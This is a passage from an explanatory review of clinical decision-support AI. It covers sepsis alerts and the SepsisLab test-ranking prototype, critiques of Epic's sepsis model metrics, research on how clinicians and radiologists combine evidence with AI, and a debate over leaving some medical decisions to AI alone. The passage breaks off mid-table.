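The researchers first followed six intensive care teams on morning rounds in four hospitals of one academic system and interviewed seven clinicians. Then 25 fellows, doctors in the last stage of specialist training, thought aloud as they decided on fluids, vasopressors and diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) for four complicated sepsis cases from a hospital database. Each fellow worked through one case without AI and three with AI, each with a different display from the seven the researchers had built. For each case, the model found the 100 most similar past patients,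 and the cues summarised what had happened to those patients.

| Cue | What it showed | How it influenced the fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent features | Up to three ways in which the patient was typical of similar patients | No influence observed |
| Unusual features | The ways in which the patient differed most | They looked for an explanation of conflicting signs |
| Risk score | How many similar patients died or needed vasopressors | High or low scores confirmed a plan; middling ones encouraged them to gather information |
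| Difference in risk between plans | Whether patients on one plan did better than the others | They chose between plans, or felt free to follow their usual practice if there was no difference |
| Common action | How often past clinicians had chosen a plan | Common plans reassured them; rare ones made them think again |
| Consensus action | Whether past clinicians had chosen one plan in more than 60% of similar cases | A consensus often decided the matter; its absence suggested that several plans were reasonable |
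| Plan mention | A treatment listed as an option | They considered a treatment they might have overlooked |
| Recommended plan | A treatment presented as the best | They accepted it, adapted it, or rejected it with reasons |

The fellows alternated between assessing the patient and comparing plans, which supports the premise that such decisions are processes. They also used treatments as tests, for example giving a little fluid to see how the patient responded. One clinician on the rounds said, "response to treatment is diagnostic information."

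A cue could help even when it was misleading. For one woman with low blood pressure, the display flagged a history of heart valve disease, which would be a reason to limit fluids, but her latest heart scan showed no valve disease. Four of the five fellows who saw the flag looked further, decided the disease had resolved and concluded she could take more fluid. None of the six fellows who saw no AI gave her more than a litre, although the doctor who actually treated her did.

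Disagreement could also be productive. One fellow was puzzled that stopping both fluids and vasopressors had the best predicted outcome for a patient. The fellow then realised that a sedative might be lowering the patient's blood pressure, gave some fluid anyway, and planned to stop treatment if she improved.

The study didn't measure whether any of these decisions were good. Most displays combined several cues, and only five or six fellows saw each display for a given patient, so the table lists effects worth testing. The fellows may also have been more open to help than senior doctors would be.

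### Where the guidelines already give the answer

Clinicians in both parts of the study wanted different help for different decisions. When they first suspect sepsis, they readily start antibiotics, fluids and vasopressors, because guidelines and hospital rules call for it and delay can do more harm than overtreatment. New information is unlikely to change what they do at that point. For these decisions, they wanted the AI to confirm that they had followed the guidelines, which gave them extra confidence, or to remind colleagues who hadn't memorised the guidelines.

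The clinicians were more interested in other cues for decisions the guidelines don't cover, such as how much fluid to give or when to withdraw one of several treatments. One clinician called their unit an "evidence-free zone." For these decisions, they wanted figures from identifiable studies or similar patients. This fits Sokol and colleagues' distinction between structured tasks, which have one best solution and may suit automation, and tasks with several defensible solutions, where the person should weigh the alternatives.

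The distinction is harder to apply at the bedside because someone has to notice that a case is unusual. Sivaraman and colleagues chose all four patients for their complexity, yet many of the fellows found some of them straightforward. A clinician who mistakes a hard case for an easy one will want confirmation when she most needs a challenge, and she may never ask for more if the software waits for her to do so.

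### Twelve clinicians with a chatbot

A chatbot can help with any step, so how clinicians use one can show what they choose when nobody has fixed the AI's role. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, gave 12 US clinicians two difficult cases drawn from real records, both of transplant patients with severe infections. The clinicians could not simply apply a standard treatment. One patient, for example, had damaged kidneys and a severe penicillin allergy, and each possible antibiotic had drawbacks.

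In 86% of the encounters, the clinicians used the chatbot to look up facts such as doses and contraindications. They gave it detailed patient information in 82%, but in 70% they only scanned the reply for the part they wanted. One clinician stated a complete antibiotic plan aloud, asked only about the dose of one drug for a patient with poor kidney function, and dismissed most of the long answer, including the alternatives. These percentages describe at most 24 encounters. Several clinicians said that the chatbot could do deeper analysis and that they were deliberately keeping it to a narrow role.

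This counts against the hope that clinicians will reason with an AI simply because it can reason, but it counts less against process-oriented support in general. A doctor who forms a plan and then checks a dose with the software has done her own thinking and received help with one step. But because she chose that step, the software will not correct a mistake she doesn't suspect. Clinicians who found it hardest to commit to a decision tended to look only for confirmation, although the groups were too small to establish a pattern.

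The setting made some difference. For part of the session, the researchers asked the last five clinicians to write a note to a specialist, as they might at work, and use it as their question to the chatbot. These clinicians read the replies more critically than the first seven had. They checked whether the reply had picked up the main problem, and one complained that it listed an assessment as a step when it should have started with oxygen. Writing the note may have helped by making them organise the case, whatever the chatbot replied. The two groups were also different people, so the comparison is only suggestive.

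Many of the clinicians wanted a single clear answer. Faced with a ranked list of diagnoses, one asked which the chatbot would choose. Another said that a confidence of 63% did not correspond to any decision they make. The clinicians also liked tables, cards and graphs that showed all the options at once, partly because these made the leading option easy to spot. Some displays that let clinicians compare evidence may therefore serve, in practice, as a quick way to find a recommendation.

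### Evidence can steer a decision too

The clinicians' habit of looking for the leading option exposes a weakness in the case for evaluative AI. Miller argues that people can't overrely on a recommendation they never receive, but they can work out what it would have been from the evidence. In the example of the breathless man, anyone can add up the weights for each diagnosis and pick the highest total. Le and colleagues note that a model can make its prediction this way when the diagnoses start out equally likely.

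The choice of evidence matters as much as its accuracy. With all three findings on the screen, the probability of a clot is 39%. If the software leaves out the fever, perhaps because the display has room for only two findings, the same calculation gives 66%. Each number shown is still correct, so a physician checking them one by one would find no error. A recommendation to treat for a clot might at least have prompted her to ask what else could explain the findings.

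The sepsis study shows signs of this effect. For a man in his seventies, every AI display mentioned diuretics in some way. Of the 19 fellows who saw a display, 12 considered giving diuretics, and nine of those did. Only one of the six who saw no AI considered them. The groups are so small that chance could explain the gap, and some of the displays also showed better predicted outcomes with diuretics. Still, one fellow said that diuretics might not have come to mind without the display. Displays that openly recommended a plan seldom changed a fellow's own assessment unless the fellow first found a new reason to agree.

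Another patient was a woman in her eighties for whom extra fluid could mean needing a ventilator. Every fellow who saw that most past clinicians had withheld vasopressors in similar cases gave her fluids instead. The doctor who had treated her also withheld vasopressors, but gave diuretics to remove fluid. Her doctor's choice doesn't prove the fellows wrong, but the case shows how accurate information about one treatment can push people towards another treatment that the information doesn't cover.

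Steering of this kind is harder to detect than overreliance on a recommendation, because a list of findings has no single answer to score as right or wrong. To detect it, researchers would have to vary the list's contents and see whether decisions change.

Timing makes the problem harder to avoid. Zhang and Reicherts found that early suggestions can give people fresh ideas but may also make them fixate on one idea, while late suggestions may reach people who have already settled on a plan. They suggest offering help when the user has a rough idea but is still weighing it. Several of the fellows similarly wanted to look at the patient's data themselves before seeing what the AI had flagged. Looking first gives a clinician her own view to compare with the evidence, but somebody else has still chosen which evidence she sees.

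## A sepsis alert redesigned around missing laboratory tests

Software that selects evidence from a patient's record can use only what the record contains, which may be little more than a pulse and a temperature soon after the patient arrives at a hospital. Zhang and colleagues built a prototype called SepsisLab that suggests which missing laboratory tests would most reduce the uncertainty in its sepsis forecast. They designed it to replace an alert that clinicians were ignoring, so the study covers both the complaints about the alert and its redesign.

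### Six clinicians and the Epic alert

The alert came from the Epic Sepsis Model, part of the electronic record software that Epic Systems supplies to many US hospitals. The model recalculates its risk score every 15 minutes. Zhang and colleagues interviewed five physicians and a nurse from one hospital, recruited through the researchers' colleagues and those colleagues' contacts. All six had used the alert, and they had between 4 and 17 years of experience. The researchers sorted their complaints about the alert into five kinds.

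The first was that the alert came late. An emergency physician estimated that staff who relied strictly on the tool would diagnose sepsis three or four hours later than they would on their own. Sometimes the alert went off shortly after a physician had diagnosed sepsis, ordered tests and started antibiotics.

The alert was also often wrong. The same physician said that emergency doctors already face more than 20 interruptions an hour, so they tune out additional false alerts. The hospital still required staff to respond to each alert, for example by noting that treatment had started. According to one participant, staff could silence it for only 15 or 30 minutes at a time.

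Staff also didn't understand why the score might be lower for an obvious case than for a less obvious one. Epic showed how much each factor contributed to the score, but so deep in the interface that only one of the six knew about it. Five of the six said they ignored the score because they didn't know what to do when it was high or low.

The fifth complaint, that the alert supports the wrong step, is partly the researchers' interpretation. They infer from the missing next step that clinicians feel the software is competing with them for the final decision. One physician did object that it "tries to just make a decision", and another participant would have preferred a simple reminder to think about sepsis. But participants said more about false alarms and delays than about rivalry. An emergency physician gave better evidence for the complaint. She seems to have thought the prompts were correct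 most of the time but still found them useless, because she wanted help with which tests and treatments to order and when, which a more accurate risk score would not provide.

### What the 13% probably means

Zhang and colleagues report that the Epic alert had a "sensitivity" of 13% and a false positive rate of 87%, but the 13% is probably its precision, the share of its alerts that are correct. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom an alert catches, and the false positive rate is the share of patients without sepsis for whom it fires, so there is no reason for the two to add up to 100%. An alert's precision and its share of false alarms always do.

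The best-known evaluation of the model supports this reading. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model generated alerts for 6,971 hospitalizations but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, so it caught 843:

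precision = 843 / 6,971 = 12%

sensitivity = 843 / 2,552 = 33%

false positive rate = 6,128 / 35,903 = 17%

Only the precision is close to 13%. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, did find a sensitivity of 14.7% in two Texas emergency departments when they counted only alerts within a six-hour window. But their false positive rate was below 5%, so reading the 13% as a sensitivity doesn't fit Zhang and colleagues' figures either.

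In the Michigan figures, the alert was wrong seven times out of eight and still missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Zhang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to a threshold set low to avoid missing any patient with sepsis, but a low threshold alone would not explain so many missed cases. Changing the threshold would not fix both problems, because raising it would miss even more cases and lowering it would create more false alarms.

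Many correct alerts were also redundant. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis whom the model identified had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would therefore have had to respond to alerts for about 38 patients to find one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic disputed the evaluation, objecting that the researchers had set a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false alarms. But Ostermayer and colleagues used the same threshold, a score of 6, and describe it as Epic's recommendation. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considers too imprecise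 to be clinically meaningful.

This disagreement affects the most common measure of such models, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Wong and colleagues measured 0.63 at Michigan, whereas Epic had claimed 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

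### Why the alert came late, and what a newer version changed

The lateness may have come from the data the model used. In another University of Michigan study, reported by HealthITAnalytics, the model's accuracy was only around 53% when the researchers used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that some of the model's inputs reflect clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the original model counted antibiotics among its predictors. If an order for antibiotics raises the score, the alert will tend to appear after the physician has begun treatment. That would fit the median warning time of zero minutes that Ostermayer and colleagues found.

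Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed some of these problems. Hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same visits. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original.

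So a better model relieves two of the five complaints, but only partly. At least 74% of the patients it flagged were still false alarms. When it correctly flagged a patient before staff had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a test for lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen), the median lead time was 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the health system. These medians exclude patients whom staff recognized first. The study also did not measure whether the new version saved lives. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the old version.

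Measured performance also depends on whether researchers evaluate whole patients or individual predictions. A validation that uses each patient's highest score credits the model for one high score at any point before sepsis begins, but clinicians see many scores and have to judge each one when it appears. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found that the second version had an AUC of 0.86 when evaluated by patient and 0.62 when evaluated by prediction. Precision fell from 14.5% to 4%.

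The new version also has trouble with missing data, because in the first hour it cannot give a reliable score without a complete blood count. Wong, Currey and colleagues had to exclude the 10% to 30% of patients with sepsis who met the criteria within that hour and had no blood count. Zhang and colleagues' participants wanted help at this point, when a patient has just arrived and the record is nearly empty.

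### How SepsisLab chooses a test

SepsisLab still displays a risk score, in the same form as Epic's so that clinicians would find it familiar. It adds a forecast for the next four hours, with a band showing uncertainty, and a ranked list of up to five laboratory tests. The software produces these in four steps.

The system first uses whatever measurements are available to estimate the probability *p* that the patient will develop sepsis within four hours. The model is a long short-term memory network, a type of neural network that reads measurements in chronological order and carries forward a summary of the earlier ones.

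Next, the software models the possible results of each missing test as a bell curve and estimates the curve's centre and width. It then draws a result for every missing test from these curves, calculates the forecast, and repeats this many times. The standard deviation of these forecasts, *U*, measures how widely they differ. A high *U* means that the prediction depends heavily on the missing results.

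The software then decides whether to suggest further tests. For this it uses Shannon entropy, a measure of how far a probability is from certainty:

*e* = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

With logarithms to base 2, entropy is 1 bit when *p* is 50%, the most uncertain forecast. It falls to 0.47 bits at 90% and to zero at 0% or 100%. SepsisLab suggests more tests when the entropy is above 0.25. Measured in bits, that includes every forecast between about 4% and 96%, so the software would suggest tests even for a patient whose risk it estimates at 90%.

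Finally, it ranks the tests. For each missing test *i*, it draws 500 possible results. It treats each result in turn as known, draws values for the other missing tests again, and measures how much the forecasts still differ. The average of these 500 spreads is *Uᵢ*, so

expected fall in spread from test *i* = *U* − *Uᵢ*

The software puts the test expected to reduce uncertainty the most at the top of the list. Before taking any blood, clinicians can select one or more tests and see on the chart how the results might change the forecast and narrow its uncertainty band. When a real result arrives, the software updates the forecast, and the clinician can order another test, form a new hypothesis or make a decision.

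### Two invented tests

Suppose a patient is missing two tests, A and B. Both are invented, as are all the numbers below. Each result is equally likely to be high or low, whatever the other one is, and the model's forecast depends on both:

| Test A | Test B | Forecast risk of sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | 80% |
| High | Low | 60% |
| Low | High | 40% |
| Low | Low | 20% |

The average forecast is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, so the software suggests more tests. The standard deviation of the four forecasts is 22.4 percentage points. Knowing the result of test A would leave two forecasts 20 points apart (standard deviation 10), while knowing the result of test B would leave two forecasts 40 points apart (standard deviation 20).

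| Test | Spread now | Spread if the result were known | Expected fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22.4 | 10 | 12.4 |
| B | 22.4 | 20 | 2.4 |

Test A therefore comes first. If both results come back high, the forecast is 80% and the spread is zero, because no results are missing. But the entropy is still 0.72 bits, well above the threshold of 0.25, and there is no test left to order. Zhang and colleagues call both measures "uncertainty", although they behave differently. Spread depends on the missing results, so tests can remove it. Entropy also reflects how hard it is to predict sepsis from complete data, and it can rise after a test, for example when the result moves a patient's forecast from 10% to 50%.

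### Nearly the full accuracy from a tenth of the results

Zhang and colleagues tested the ranking on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. They deleted every laboratory result, to imitate a patient who has just arrived in an emergency department. They then restored only the results the software selected, 9.6% of the total, and compared both versions with the complete records. They repeated this for four types of model, and the table gives the AUC of each.

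| Laboratory results used | SepsisLab's network | Gradient boosting trees | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| The selected 9.6% | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| All | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

SepsisLab's network gained 0.11 from the full set of laboratory results and 0.10 from the selected tenth. The simpler models also got most of their gain from that tenth, so the benefit does not depend on one kind of model. This suggests that most laboratory results add little to a sepsis forecast once the model has the most informative ones.

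The table doesn't show that the software chooses tests better than a physician would. It would need a row for the tests physicians tend to order first, and preferably another for a random 9.6%. If physicians usually begin with the same few tests, SepsisLab would add little. *SepsisLab* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, reports that a later version of the algorithm chose tests better than other algorithms did on records from MIMIC-III, a Dutch database and Ohio State University's medical centre. That is a useful technical comparison, but hospitals need to know whether the software chooses tests better than their staff do.

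Stored records also limit the software's choice to tests that somebody once ordered. Such an experiment can show how to manage with fewer tests, but it can't show the value of a test that everyone overlooked, which is where a suggestion would help a physician most. And an intensive care patient whose results the researchers have deleted may differ in other ways from a patient who has just arrived at the hospital.

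The AUC of 0.89 is not directly comparable with the figures for Epic's model, which come from different patients and different definitions of sepsis. In an earlier test on another dataset, the same kind of network had an AUC of 0.84 for predicting which patients would develop sepsis within four hours. In that test, gradient boosting trees scored 0.81, and the simple checklists that hospitals use for screening scored 0.65 to 0.72.

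### Half an hour with the prototype

Zhang and colleagues then showed the prototype to the same six clinicians in sessions of about 30 minutes. The clinicians thought aloud as they reviewed ten patient cases from MIMIC-III, five with sepsis and five without, and then answered questions. All six liked the forecast over time and said they would use the suggested tests. The nurse thought a suggestion to order a test would be more useful than the existing alert because "it's giving you information." Two of the physicians indicated that the new design felt less like competition.

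The praise is not surprising, because the researchers had designed the prototype around these clinicians' complaints and asked them, among other things, how they liked the design and whether they would trust it. The researchers did not record whether the clinicians recognized sepsis sooner, ordered more useful tests or made better decisions. According to Medical Xpress (2024), Ping Zhang, one of the senior researchers, believes that AI has a place in medicine only if it interacts with clinicians in a way that earns their trust. The sessions are some evidence that SepsisLab could earn that trust, but clinicians can also trust a tool that doesn't help them.

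The sessions also cannot show that the clinicians liked SepsisLab because it moved support to an earlier step. Compared with the Epic alert, SepsisLab has a new model, an earlier forecast, a display of uncertainty, a more visible explanation and suggested tests. The clinicians praised the forecast, which is still a score for the final diagnosis, as warmly as the suggested tests. If the researchers had also shown them the new forecast without the suggested tests, they could have learned how much the suggestions added.

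Zhang and colleagues warn that clinicians may come to depend too much on AI systems, and one internist's reaction suggests how this could happen with tests. If the model needed certain laboratory tests, he said, "you got it, buddy, I will order those labs." The researchers quote this as a sign that the physician remains in charge of the final decision, but it could equally show overreliance at an earlier step. He seems willing to order whatever the software suggests, perhaps because a blood test feels less serious than a diagnosis. A clinician who would question a diagnosis may still accept a poor suggestion for a test.

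The chart may also be easy to misread. Nobody knows before a test whether the result will raise or lower the estimated risk, but another internist liked the idea of seeing a patient's score go from 5 on arrival to 15 with the suggested laboratory result. In the invented example, test A would move the forecast to either 70% or 30%, and the average of the two is still 50%. Before the test, the software can reasonably show that the band would narrow. If the chart shows the line itself rising, a clinician might see a sign of danger before any blood has been drawn for the test.

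Some clinicians doubted that a more complex model would be reliable, and the second internist suggested presenting information in stages to avoid showing too much at once. Zhang and colleagues also noticed that nurses receive the alerts and decide whether to call a physician, while physicians decide what to order. A ranked list of tests suits the physician's task better than the nurse's, but both would see the same screen.

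### A surer model and a better-off patient

SepsisLab ranks tests by how much they would reduce the uncertainty in the model's forecast, but a physician cares about whether a result would change what she does. Suppose the physician in the invented example would start antibiotics at any risk above 15%. All four possible forecasts are above that, so neither test can change the treatment, even though test A would cut the spread by more than half. If she would treat only above 50%, the result of test A would determine whether she treats, and test B would add nothing.

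The first situation is common when a patient may have sepsis. The clinicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' study of reasoning cues readily started antibiotics at the first suspicion. Yin and colleagues cite research suggesting that diagnosing sepsis an hour earlier may raise a patient's chance of survival by 4%. If a physician delays treatment until the software's band is narrow enough, the suggestion could hurt the patient. She can avoid this by treating and testing at the same time, but then the test has to be useful for something other than deciding whether to treat.

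Many tests are useful for reasons other than improving the forecast, and the ranking doesn't account for this. A blood culture can show which bacterium is responsible and so which antibiotic will work. It takes at least eight hours, so its result can't narrow a forecast for the next four. A physician would still order it, but a list based only on the forecast would be unlikely to include it. The ranking formula also leaves out the cost of a test, the time it takes and the blood it requires. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ordering every test would be costly and inhumane, and they leave it to the clinician to weigh the benefit shown on the chart against the cost.

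A narrow band can also be wrong. Yin and colleagues divide the variance of a prediction into two parts:

total uncertainty = uncertainty from missing values + uncertainty from the model's parameters

They found that the first part dominates at the beginning of a hospital stay. This supports suggesting tests early, when the most information is missing, but more tests can't remove the second part. Neither part covers a mistake built into the training data. If a model has learned to use a physician's suspicion as a sign of sepsis, its alerts will still come late when the data are complete, and it will assign them high confidence.

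The estimates of missing results have a similar weakness. Yin and colleagues trained their software to fill gaps by hiding known results and having it predict them, so it could learn only from patients who had the test. Physicians may have ordered the test because those patients looked ill. For a patient who looks well, the software may then predict a worse result than is likely and overstate how much the test would reveal.

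Yin and colleagues present SepsisLab as ready to integrate into clinicians' work, but no clinical trial of it appears to have been published. A useful trial would randomly assign clinicians to see the new forecast with or without the suggested tests. It would need to measure how many tests they order, how soon patients with sepsis receive antibiotics, how many patients die, and how many are treated unnecessarily. If the suggestions led only to more blood tests and narrower uncertainty bands, they would not have resolved the clinicians' original complaint that the alert did not help them decide what to do.

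## The case for leaving some decisions to the AI

The designs described so far, from Penda's red warnings to SepsisLab's ranked tests, all leave the final decision to a clinician. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that this arrangement will increasingly make care worse. They think AI alone is likely to outperform physicians, even physicians who use AI, at tasks such as diagnosis. If they are right, hospitals should focus less on how clinicians and AI can decide together and more on which cases each should take.

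### When checking adds mistakes

Emanuel and his co-authors say AI already rivals or outperforms licensed physicians at five tasks: getting relevant information from the patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. They expect the gap to widen, because AI is improving quickly while physicians who rely on it may lose skill. Robert Wachter, the San Francisco physician, instead expects the best care to come from physicians aided by AI, and calls AI-only care the "economy class" of medicine.

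The essay's main argument is that a person who checks a very accurate system can also spoil its right answers. In Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), an interview, Emanuel gives the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. Suppose the AI is wrong for a share *e* of patients, the physician corrects a share *c* of those mistakes, and she changes a share *f* of the right answers to wrong ones. Then

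accuracy gained by checking = *ec* − (1 − *e*)*f*

Emanuel's AI makes one mistake per 1,000 patients. A physician who always catches that mistake but wrongly changes 1% of the AI's right answers corrects one error and introduces about ten. If an AI is right only 85% of the time, a physician who catches half of its mistakes and wrongly changes 5% of its right answers corrects 75 errors per 1,000 patients and introduces about 43, so her checking helps.

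Physicians could avoid the problem by overruling the AI less as it improves. Emanuel and colleagues doubt that physicians will, because of algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), Emanuel and colleagues cite evidence that about 75% of studies on the topic find this tendency and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. The Nairobi trial offers some support, since officers there often failed to act on sound red warnings.

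Checking can also delay treatment. In a 2023 randomised trial that the essay cites, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose physicians adjusted it. This is one of the essay's better examples because the patients were real and the task was narrow, with blood sugar readings to show whether each change had worked. *AI clinical judgment is what AI chatbots still lack* (Lazarus, 2026) describes a state-approved experiment in Utah that has let an AI platform renew prescriptions without a physician. For decisions as routine as these renewals, a physician's review may take more time than it is worth, though critics see a regulatory loophole.

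The essay's comparison with chess is less persuasive. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and by 2017 AI alone had surpassed the best teams of humans and computers. Chess shows that human help can become worthless, but chess players can see the whole board and soon learn who won. Physicians often have incomplete information and don't soon learn whether they were right. Two of the essay's writers also have a financial interest in its conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

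### What 106 experiments found

Emanuel and colleagues rely on a large meta-analysis for their claim that combinations of humans and AI do worse than a superior AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size.

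| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people and AI together did not achieve complementarity, which means outperforming the better of the two alone. They did achieve it where people alone outperformed the AI. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's help, still below the AI alone. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good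 at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

These results support the essay's warning about checking a superior AI, but they provide little evidence about dividing the work. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was slightly positive (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether the approach works. The idea of dividing tasks could also favour process-oriented support, in which software searches a scan and a pathologist judges what it finds.

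The losses may also reflect how researchers ran the experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. A typical study had one session, about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included feedback. When people saw the AI's explanations without feedback, the human and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (+0.30), though its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

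No study in the set compared the same task with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap. If feedback does help, hospitals could improve joint decisions by telling clinicians what happened to their patients. That would be easier for a diagnosis that a biopsy can confirm than for a drug dose in sepsis.

### Radiologists who counted one X-ray twice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues looked for why experts fail to benefit from an accurate AI. They asked 227 professional radiologists to judge chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Some judged the same patients under every condition, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would be less likely to remember their earlier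 answers.

The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing them did not improve the radiologists' average performance. The radiologists did use the predictions, moving their own estimates towards them. Seeing the predictions improved their performance when the AI was very confident and worsened it when the AI was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve their judgments.

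Agarwal and colleagues found two errors in how the radiologists combined the evidence. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of what they had seen themselves, although both came partly from the same X-ray. A simplified version of the calculation shows how the two errors interact:

new odds = old odds × *H* × *A*^*b*

Here *H* is how many times more likely the radiologist's own finding is in patients with the disease than in patients without it, and *A* is the same ratio for the AI's prediction. The exponent *b* is the weight she gives the AI, where 1 means she counts it in full.

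Suppose one patient in five has pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 4, and a shadow on the X-ray is four times as likely in patients who have it. The radiologist sees the shadow, which brings the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. The AI then flags pneumonia because of the same shadow. This adds no new evidence, so she should stay at 50%. If she counts the flag as new evidence at full weight, she multiplies the odds by four again and arrives at 80%. If she gives it half weight, she multiplies them by two and arrives at 67%, which is still too high even though she has underweighted the AI.

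In the researchers' model, a radiologist who only underweights the AI always benefits from it to some degree. An accurate prediction can make a radiologist's decisions worse only because of the double counting.

They then used the AI's prediction to decide whether each case should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who also sees the prediction, weighing accuracy against the cost of the radiologist's time. For most patients, the best choice was the AI alone or the radiologist alone. But if radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, joint decisions would have been best for many more patients. The result therefore supports dividing cases between the AI and radiologists only as long as radiologists can't be trained to avoid these errors.

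"Accurate" here means close to the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, since most of these conditions have no definitive test. The AI also lacks the clinical history partly because of privacy rules and logistics, and a model that could read the history would reduce the radiologists' advantage.

### Dividing the hundred patients

The earlier example of 100 patients shows what dividing the decisions between the clinician and the AI could gain. The clinician is right on 80 patients and the AI on 85. Suppose the AI is confident about 70 patients and unsure about the other 30, and a rule leaves the 70 to the AI and the 30 to the clinician.

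| AI's confidence | Patients | AI right | Clinician right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 66 | 57 | AI |
| Low | 30 | 19 | 23 | Clinician |

Together they get 66 + 23 = 89 right. She could reach the same score by reviewing all 100 patients and deferring to the AI exactly when it is confident, as in the earlier example, but that would take more time than seeing 30 patients, and the result would depend on her having the discipline to defer.

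It may also be better not to show her the AI's answer for those 30. Only the AI is right on three of them and only she is right on seven, so seeing its answer could mislead her more often than it helps. This matches the finding that radiologists did worse with the AI's help when its predictions were uncertain.

The drawback is that nobody reviews the AI's decisions for the 70 patients assigned to it. It gets four of them wrong, and the clinician would have been right on three of those. The rule also works only if the AI is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

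Somebody must therefore base the cut-off on evidence. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a general method in which experts evaluate a set of AI answers, and the organisation uses the results to decide which future answers to release and which to send to an expert. It aims to automate as much as possible while keeping the error rate among the released answers below a limit. In the example, that rate is 4 in 70, or 5.7%. A hospital with a 2% limit would have to send more patients to the clinician.

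### A chatbot as first or second opinion

Much of the interest in leaving diagnosis to AI goes back to a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, in which physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a large language model. Access to the model did not significantly improve their scores. The median score was 74% for physicians without the model and 92% for the model alone. One proposed explanation was that the physicians did not know how to question a chatbot.

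Several of the same researchers then tried to design a better collaboration. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 detailed instructions to analyse a case, list where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the physician's, and criticise both. They randomly assigned 70 US physicians to two groups. The 27 in the first-opinion group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The 43 in the second-opinion group answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

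Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. Graders scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing where it came from. They gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

| Who answered | Graded cases | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 146 | 75% |
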